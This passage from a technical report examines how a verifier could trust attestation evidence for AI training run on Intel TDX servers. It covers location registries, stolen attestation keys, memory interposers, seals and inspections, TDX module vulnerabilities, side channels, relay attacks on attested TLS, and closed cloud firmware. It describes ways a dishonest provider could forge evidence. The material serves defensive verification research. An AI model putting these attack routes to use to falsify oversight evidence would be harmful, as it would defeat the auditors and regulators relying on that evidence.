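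Google already offers such a check for TDX. According to Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*, the verifier looks up the certificate's platform identifier in a public registry. If the machine is Google's, the registry gives its location and the date when Google last provisioned its attestation certificates. The quote also contains a hash of the customer's project number, zone and virtual machine number, which ties the quote to one guest. Flashbots has added the registry check to its own verification software, so its users can tell whether a machine is in a Google data centre.

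Google's registry covers only Google's machines. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compare two designs that other companies could adopt.

The simpler one is Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement:

1. The data centre company records the unique identifiers of the machines it buys.
2. When the company installs a machine, the machine generates a new identity, which a factory reset would replace.
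3. The company signs a token stating that this identity belongs to its inventory.
4. The hardware puts the identity in every quote, and the verifier checks that it matches the token.

The other design, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) by Rezabek and colleagues, adds a second signed statement, from a TPM whose certificate the data centre company issues. The TPM's boot measurements overlap with the RTMRs, so the verifier can compare the two. If the provider rents a whole physical server and runs its own hypervisor, DCEA also uses Intel's measured-launch feature to check that hypervisor. The guest puts a hash of the TPM's signing key in its quote, which makes it harder to combine statements from two machines. Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google Cloud servers with TDX.

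Both designs could be very useful if the provider in the fine-tuning job rents its servers. The customer would have evidence that the machine is in a building the provider doesn't control, and both attacks require someone to get into that building. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes endorsements from organisations across several kinds of TEE, also relies on sites being guarded.

These proofs don't help nearly as much if the provider owns the data centre. Rezabek and colleagues assume that the data centre company won't tamper with its own machines and will issue accurate certificates. If a regulator wanted to check one of Google's own training runs, the registry's only evidence about the data centre would come from Google itself.

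An independent registry would be better. zkVerify (2025), a member of the Proof of Cloud Alliance, describes a public, append-only list that maps hardware identifiers to facilities. Several members check and sign every entry, so no single member can change the list. An outsider could use it to confirm a developer's account of where its machines are, but not to tell whether someone had put an interposer in one of them since the members checked it.

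Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach acknowledge that a colluding operator could take an endorsed machine out of the building, and that the machine would keep passing the check until the token expired or the company updated its inventory.

A stolen certification key could create the same problem without anyone moving the machine. Google's registry looks up an identifier from the certificate. A thief with that machine's key could sign quotes elsewhere with the same certificate, and the lookup would still return a Google data centre. DCEA would make this harder, because the thief would also need a matching statement from the TPM.

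### Revoking a stolen key

Intel can revoke the certificate for a stolen key, but only verifiers who check Intel's revocation lists will then reject quotes signed with that key. In Google's instructions, for example, this check is a separate option in the verification command.

Revoking a stolen key works only after someone discovers the theft. A burglary at a data centre might leave signs that an honest operator would report, but a provider that copied a key from its own server would have no reason to tell anyone. Quotes forged with that key would look exactly like real ones. The verifier might catch the provider if the same platform identifier appeared in two places at once, but a careful provider would avoid this by switching off the original machine.

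Requiring the latest security updates would help a little, because the certification key changes with the machine's patch level. But the provider could extract the new key too, since the updates don't change the memory encryption that made it possible to extract the old one.

Intel can fix software flaws more easily than the memory encryption problem. Swidowski and colleagues found five vulnerabilities in TDX, and Intel fixed them all in a new version of the module. It then planned a recovery process that lets verifiers tell which machines have the fix. Intel has indicated to Chuang and colleagues that it can't fix the memory encryption problem on current processors with a microcode update.

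Revocation also doesn't prevent DDRop's forged measurement, because the correct key on the correct machine signs it. If someone detected the attack, Intel could revoke that machine's certificate, but the provider could repeat the attack on another server.

### Inspections, seals and cameras

An inspector who opened a server could see an interposer. O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-evident if it lets an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply but doesn't stop it. Petrie and Aarne suggest using seals and round-the-clock video, as in nuclear monitoring, and most data centres already have cameras.

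Inspections have to begin before the provider can tamper with the machine. Once the provider has copied a key, it can remove the interposer, and an inspection the next day would find an ordinary server. The verifier would therefore want seals in place from delivery, or at least from a visit after which the machine gets new keys.

Remote monitoring has also become less useful. Earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and slowed the memory, and a performance test might have detected the slowdown. DDRop's board is compact, runs at normal speed and takes minutes to install.

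Random inspections work best if the provider has to tamper with many machines. An inspector who opens 100 of a cluster's 1,000 servers will probably find an interposer if ten servers contain one, but has only a 10 percent chance if a single server does. Petrie and Aarne concede that people have apparently broken some Cold War seals, but think it would be difficult to tamper with a large fraction of a data centre unnoticed. That argument is fairly strong for a frontier training run, except for the few machines that could act as a bridge. It is much weaker for the fine-tuning job, which might use only one server.

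Ordinary repairs make this harder because technicians in a cluster this size regularly open servers to replace failed parts, and each repair breaks a seal. Either someone independent would have to watch the repair and reseal the machine, or the verifier would have to treat that server's later quotes as unreliable.

### Memory that can detect old data

Inspections could be less strict if the processor could protect its memory from an interposer. TDX offers two levels of memory protection, but neither provides freshness.

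| Protection | What it prevents | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Logical integrity | Software on the host reading or changing a guest's private memory | The default in TDX |
| Cryptographic integrity | Some physical tampering as well, such as changes made under a different guest's key | Optional on fifth-generation Xeon and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores |
| Freshness | Someone returning old data as if it were current | Not available in TDX |

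De Meulemeester and colleagues compare encrypted memory without freshness to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. If someone stops a new line from being written, the old line remains and still looks valid.

Cryptographic integrity is more useful to a cloud customer than to an auditor. It would stop DDRop from corrupting another guest's memory, because each guest has its own key. It wouldn't stop attackers from forging the launch measurement of a guest they launched themselves, which is what a dishonest provider would want to do. A verifier should still prefer cryptographic integrity, which Intel says gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

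Intel's older SGX chips for personal computers protected against replay. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel dropped this protection on servers to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. One way to protect against replay is to use a hash tree like the one in a transparency log, with its root inside the processor. A simple tree over 64-byte blocks would have 23 levels for 512 megabytes and 34 for a terabyte. Every write would have to update the hashes above the changed block, though a good design could avoid much of that work.

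Freshness alone wouldn't stop TEE.fail, because current servers always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. Someone watching the memory can learn from the repetitions. *TEE Anchor* identifies this as a major root cause of both TEE.fail and Battering RAM, and notes that fixing it would require changing the processor's encryption engine. A provider's existing servers would stay vulnerable until it replaced them.

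### Hardware built for verification

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes new hardware designed on the assumption that its owner might attack it. The design adds two parts to an AI chip. A guarantee processor would check how the chip is used and sign a certificate if the work followed the agreed rules. A secure enclosure would protect the chip and the processor from tampering, ideally even by a state.

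Petrie and Aarne would choose the enclosure according to its purpose. An enclosure that shows when someone has opened it may be enough for checking past training. Guaranteeing how a developer will use its chips in future would require an enclosure that disables the chip before an attacker could get around the rules. The enclosure could also derive its secret key from measurements of tiny physical variations in its walls. Cutting through a wall would change these measurements and destroy the key, even with the power off.

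Similar protection exists for much smaller devices. IBM and Private Machines sell four products with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, but researchers did break an older IBM device, and Petrie and Aarne aren't sure the four products would withstand an attack by a state. AI chips are harder to enclose because they draw hundreds of watts and the heat has to escape.

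False alarms could also be expensive. If each GPU's enclosure gave one false alarm every ten years on average, a cluster of 8,000 GPUs would have about 66 during a 30-day run. That might be tolerable if each alarm only led to an inspection, but probably not if it permanently disabled the chip.

Both sides would also have to trust the new device. A developer might fear that it leaks model weights, and a rival government might fear that it contains a hidden way around the rules. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips, or using several guarantee processors from different manufacturers and checking that their results agree.

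The main drawback is that deployment would be slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading AI chips, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers had begun in December 2026, the new chips would have displaced the old ones between about mid-2030 and late 2034. Adding a device to existing machines would be faster, but an attacker might be able to disconnect it more easily.

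In the meantime, a verifier could check the training on a guarded machine in a neutral data centre, while the developer trains on its own servers. AFTUNE recomputes randomly chosen blocks of a run, and needs a trustworthy machine only for that recomputation. The developer would have to send the data centre the weights and data for the chosen blocks, and trust it not to steal them with an interposer.

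## Firmware flaws, side channels and redirected connections

Guards and inspectors can keep an interposer out of a server, but the provider may be able to cheat without opening the case. It could exploit a flaw in the TDX module, learn a secret by watching how the guest uses shared hardware, or answer the verifier from a different machine.

### Security reviews of the TDX module

In 2023, Google's reviewers confirmed 10 vulnerabilities in version 1.0 of the TDX module. Microsoft's reviewers examined 29 possible attack vectors in version 1.5 and confirmed six vulnerabilities.

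Google's engineers reviewed version 1.5 of the TDX module in 2025. Intel had added partitioning and live migration, which moves a running trust domain to another server, and the module had grown by 34,862 lines of code. Swidowski and colleagues found five vulnerabilities. Four could leak parts of the module's memory to a malicious host or guest, and the fifth let a hypervisor take over a trust domain completely. *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026) lists another 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggested improvements.

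Outside reviewers keep finding flaws in code Intel has already tested. The counts don't show whether the module is getting safer, because the teams looked at different code. Searching for flaws is also getting easier. Google's team used Gemini 2.5 Pro alongside manual review, and a provider could now search the module's public source code with much stronger models.

Swidowski and colleagues couldn't review MCHECK, the program that checks a server's configuration for TDX, because its source code wasn't available. They call it undocumented and complex. Intel lists MCHECK flaws in its May and August 2025 patch rounds, so outsiders have good reason to want to review the code.

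### How live migration exposed running guests

Cloud companies migrate guests so they can repair or update a server without stopping customers' work. The host's hypervisor can't copy a trust domain's private memory, so each server runs a helper called a migration trust domain. The two helpers check each other's attestation evidence against a migration policy and exchange encryption keys. The guest takes no part in this and gets no sign that it is being moved.

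The flaw, CVE-2025-30513, let a dishonest host turn on debug mode for the migrated copy of a guest. The host could do this after the customer had checked a quote and sent its data. The quote would still show debug mode off, because it was off when the quoting enclave signed the quote. The attack also worked with one server as both source and destination, so a provider with a single machine could have read a guest's memory while the guest kept running.

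The flaw affects only guests whose settings allow migration. A quote includes this setting, and Swidowski and colleagues advise customers to check that migration is off until the fix is fully deployed. A training job usually doesn't need migration, because it can save a checkpoint and resume on another server.

Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited the five flaws against its customers. This is reassuring about Google's cloud, but it doesn't cover servers in a provider's own building.

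Google's team also left the migration helper's software out of the review because it wasn't ready. In November 2026 Intel disclosed three critical vulnerabilities in that software, one of which might let an attacker run code remotely, according to OffSeq's *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (2026). Another, CVE-2026-44685, lets an attacker bypass authentication by spoofing. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-44685* (2026) gives Intel's severity score as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no known exploitation. The attacker needs administrator-level privileges, which a provider has on its own servers. Since the helper decides which machine may receive a guest, an impostor machine that passed its checks could probably obtain the guest's memory.

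A verifier who has to allow migration should therefore review the helper and its policy as carefully as the guest. The policy should also set a minimum patch level for the destination. Otherwise the provider could start the guest on a patched server, pass attestation, and then move it to a vulnerable one.

### Patch levels in a quote

A quote contains security version numbers instead of release names such as 1.5.24. The verifier's software looks up the numbers in Intel's signed patch data and returns a date, a status such as "UpToDate" or "OutOfDate", and a list of relevant security advisories.

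The 12-month delay that Fortanix raised with Intel still applies to the default patch data, which won't reflect the flaws Google found until 10 February 2027. In December 2026, a verifier using the default data can get "UpToDate" for a server whose host could take over a migratable guest. Intel also offers an "early" version of the data, which it updates on the day of disclosure.

A server may need another update even after the flaws Google found are fixed. The affected versions below come from Intel's February and August 2026 advisories.

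| | Disclosed February 2026 | Disclosed August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon** | Module 1.5.20 and earlier | Module 1.5.28 and earlier |
| **Xeon 6 with performance cores** | Module 2.0.12 and earlier | Module 2.0.16 and earlier |
| **Most serious consequence** | The host takes over a migratable guest | An attacker gains extra privileges and reads protected data |
| **Who found the flaws** | Google found five and Intel one | Intel |

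A server that received version 1.5.24 to fix the flaws Google found is therefore vulnerable to the August ones. Some Xeon 6 processors need new microcode as well as a current module, to fix a high-severity flaw that Intel (2026) disclosed on the same day in August.

For a new training job, the verifier should check that debug mode is off and refuse a quote if the early patch data lists any trusted component as out of date. It should also refuse a quote if migration is on and the verifier hasn't approved the helper and its policy.

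An honest provider may need time to install an update, especially if its hypervisor can't replace the module while guests are running. The provider would then have to restart the server, which would interrupt a training run lasting several weeks. The verifier could allow a short grace period, but the case for one is much weaker when the provider controls the host and is the party that would exploit the flaw.

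### Rechecking old quotes after a disclosure

Suppose the customer accepted a quote in January 2026 from a server running module 1.5.20. In February, Intel disclosed that a host could take over migratable guests on that version. The old quote's signature is still valid, but the early patch data now lists the server as out of date. The provider might have been able to cheat, but the new status doesn't show whether it did.

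The customer can narrow the risk by checking the quote again to see whether migration was on. If it was off, the provider couldn't have used the takeover flaw on that guest. If it was on, the customer should consider who controlled the host. A cloud company with no stake in the training would have had little reason to attack the guest, but a provider running its own servers might have had one. The customer could then ask for a recheck of sampled training blocks, if someone saved the values needed for it.

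The date of disclosure isn't a safe cut-off. The flaw was in the module before Google found it, and a provider could have discovered it independently and kept quiet.

The customer should also repeat the check with current software. In August, Intel (2026) disclosed that versions 1.14 to 1.23 of its attestation software could omit security-relevant information when verifying a quote. Intel's patch guidance appears to describe the same problem: the list of advisories could leave out some about the TDX module, although the overall status was correct. A customer who knowingly accepted an out-of-date server based on that list may have missed a serious flaw. Version 1.24 fixes the problem, but the customer can recheck an old job only if they kept the quote itself and not just the result of the check.

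### What a host can learn through side channels

A guest shares processor caches and other hardware with the host. The host can sometimes work out which parts of memory the guest is using by observing timing and cache activity. If the guest's memory use depends on a secret, the host may learn it.

The host learns much more if it can pause the guest after every instruction, which researchers call single-stepping. Intel strengthened its defence against this in module version 1.5.06. In *TDXploit*, Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues (2025) bypassed the new defence and single-stepped the guest with over 99.99 percent accuracy, which was higher than they achieved without the defence. They tested this by attacking the OpenSSL library's implementation of ECDSA, a common signature method. With a separate cache attack, they recovered a full encryption key from an implementation of AES that looks up values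 in tables. They also combined the two techniques to steal the secret used to generate one-time login codes after observing the guest only once.

*TDXRay*, by researchers from the University of California San Diego, CISPA and Google, reports that a malicious cloud host can infer sensitive data from real programs in a trust domain. Intel replied, in a document also titled *TDXRay* (2026), that software inside the guest can prevent the attack by following Intel's guidance on side channels. In practice, this means writing code whose memory accesses don't depend on secrets.

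That advice is reasonable for a cryptographic library, whose developers often write code this way already, but it is much less practical for a training system. A tokenizer looks up pieces of text in a table, so its memory accesses depend on the training data, and few providers would rewrite all the software that handles that data. A customer with confidential data should assume that some of it could leak to a determined host.

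For a verifier, the effect depends on what leaks:

| What leaks | Direct harm | Can the provider use it to falsify evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data or weights | The customer or model owner loses a secret | No |
| The monitor's signing key | Anyone with the key can sign as the monitor | Yes, it can sign false training records |
| The quoting enclave's attestation key | Anyone with the key can sign quotes | Yes, it can invent measurements for any guest |

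If only training data leaks, the measurements are still accurate and the record of the run is as reliable as before. A provider that already has the data gains nothing by stealing it. A leaked signing key does more harm, because an attacker can use it to sign false evidence.

The customer can reduce this risk by relying less on the monitor's key. At the end of the job, the monitor can put a hash of the whole training record in REPORTDATA and request a new quote. Someone who stole only the monitor's key couldn't produce that quote, because the quoting enclave signs it with a different key. The monitor should also use a new key for each run and a signing library that resists side channels.

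### A genuine quote from the wrong machine

The customer normally talks to the guest over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure websites. In attested TLS, the guest also supplies a quote so the customer knows what software is at the other end. This helps only if the quote is reliably linked to the connection. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* discussed this problem as early as 2018.

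In a relay attack, the provider runs the approved guest on one server and a modified guest on another. The customer's connection ends at the modified guest, which passes on a genuine quote from the approved one. All six of the customer's checks succeed, so the customer sends its dataset to the modified guest.

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, give details of seven ways to prevent this, all of which failed. Each method puts something about the connection in REPORTDATA during the handshake, the exchange of messages that opens a TLS connection. Four of them use a single value:

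- the random number in the client's TLS message
- a separate random number for attestation
- the server's public key
- the "early exporter", a value calculated near the start of the handshake.

The other three combine these values. Sardar and colleagues modelled all seven in ProVerif, a program similar to Tamarin, and proved that every one allows relay attacks. The full paper, accepted by the security conference ESORICS 2026, led to a public vulnerability record, CVE-2026-33697, rated 7.5 out of 10 for severity.

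A random number alone doesn't help, because the modified server can pass it on. The server's public key gives much better protection, because the modified server also needs the matching private key. Researchers disagree about how likely an attacker is to get that private key. *TEE Anchor* argues that, under its assumptions, the key can leak only through a physical attack. Sardar and colleagues reply that faulty software or poor random numbers could also expose it, citing an AMD processor flaw that produced insufficiently random values. Rauscher and colleagues' results favour Sardar and colleagues' more cautious view, since a side channel can also reveal keys without a physical attack.

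Products that used these methods included Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists Meta's system among those affected. Sardar (2026) notes that the security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system extensively, but without formal methods. In September, Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable.

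Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* accepts the findings but argues that they affect one way of linking a quote to a connection, not confidential computing as a whole. Anjuna has an interest in saying this because it sells a competing design, but the distinction is correct. The quotes in these attacks are genuine and their measurements accurately describe the approved guest, but the customer is wrong about which machine it is talking to.

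### Linking the quote to the connection

Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake, when the two ends already share a secret. The guest can then tie its evidence to that secret. A machine relaying messages between two separate connections wouldn't share the same secret with both ends. Sardar (2026) bases the proposal on Exported Authenticators, an existing TLS extension for proving an identity over an open connection. The guest can also attest again later, which suits a training job that lasts for weeks. In September, the company Privasys switched to attesting after the handshake. The formal analysis of the new protocol was still under way when Sardar described the protocol.

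TLSLatch, the system in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), takes a different approach. When a TLS connection opens, each side chooses a secret number and sends a public value calculated from it, called a key share. Each then combines its own secret with the other side's share to get the same encryption key. TLSLatch puts a hash of the server's key share in the evidence:

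b = H(Encode(server role, group, Y))

Here Y is the server's key share, and the group is the set of numbers used in the calculation. In a toy version, the server raises 5 to the power of its secret number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23. The approved guest chooses 6 and gets a share of 8, while a modified server chooses 13 and gets 21. The customer receives 21 but finds a hash of 8 in the quote, so it refuses the connection. The modified server could send 8 instead, but it couldn't work out the encryption key without the secret number 6.

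Each connection has a new key share, so stealing the server's long-term private key isn't enough to defeat this check. TLSLatch also works with existing TLS software, but it depends on the guest's kernel and TLS library to generate the secret number properly and keep it inside the guest. Sardar and colleagues argue that preventing relay attacks requires a shared secret in the evidence, whereas Y is public. TLSLatch wasn't among the seven methods they tested, so testing it with the same tools would help settle the disagreement.

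Relay attacks have a fairly limited effect on a finished training record. If the approved monitor puts the record's hash in REPORTDATA, the customer can check the record regardless of how it arrived. The danger is greater when the customer uploads confidential data or accepts progress reports only because they came over an attested connection. In a cluster, servers that exchange gradients over weak attested connections could also let an unapproved machine into the run.

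Some attacks redirect a customer's connection to a machine the customer didn't intend to use, which may still pass attestation. *TEE Anchor* treats these diversion attacks as a threat only when someone can physically tamper with that machine, and proposes to rule them out with evidence of which organisation runs it. Like other proofs of location, this evidence wouldn't help a regulator who suspects that organisation.

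### Cloud firmware that customers cannot inspect

A customer may reach the right machine and find it fully patched, but still not know what its firmware does. According to ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, confidential computing aims to exclude the boot firmware, host operating system and hypervisor from the trusted computing base, because the cloud company typically supplies them. But Eisoldt and colleagues found that, in practice, the major cloud companies keep control of critical parts of the trusted computing base.

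Closed firmware is a particular problem for TDX because the RTMRs are only as reliable as the firmware that takes the first measurements. A matching MRTD doesn't show that the firmware is reliable, because the customer got the reference value from the cloud company. Each firmware update also produces a new hash, which the customer has to accept without being able to see what changed.

Some clouds add a virtual TPM, a software imitation of the security chip, to record measurements or store keys. Eisoldt and colleagues point out that virtual TPMs typically keep their permanent storage in a file on the host. The file is often encrypted, but encryption doesn't necessarily stop the host from altering it or restoring an older copy. A monitor that keeps its signing key or a count of training steps there would need other protection against both.

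Some customers can't accept this arrangement. Gematik, which certifies digital health systems in Germany, requires confidential computing for electronic patient records. It insists on technical measures that prevent the infrastructure provider from reaching the cryptographic keys, so a contractual promise not to look wouldn't be enough.

For the fine-tuning job, closed firmware may be acceptable if the cloud company is independent of the provider. If the cloud company is also training the model, its firmware needs the same scrutiny as its training script. The verifier should ask for the firmware's source code and a way to rebuild the exact file, or have an independent reviewer inspect the code and rebuild the file under a confidentiality agreement. If the company refuses, the verifier can rely only on the company's claim that the first measurements are correct.
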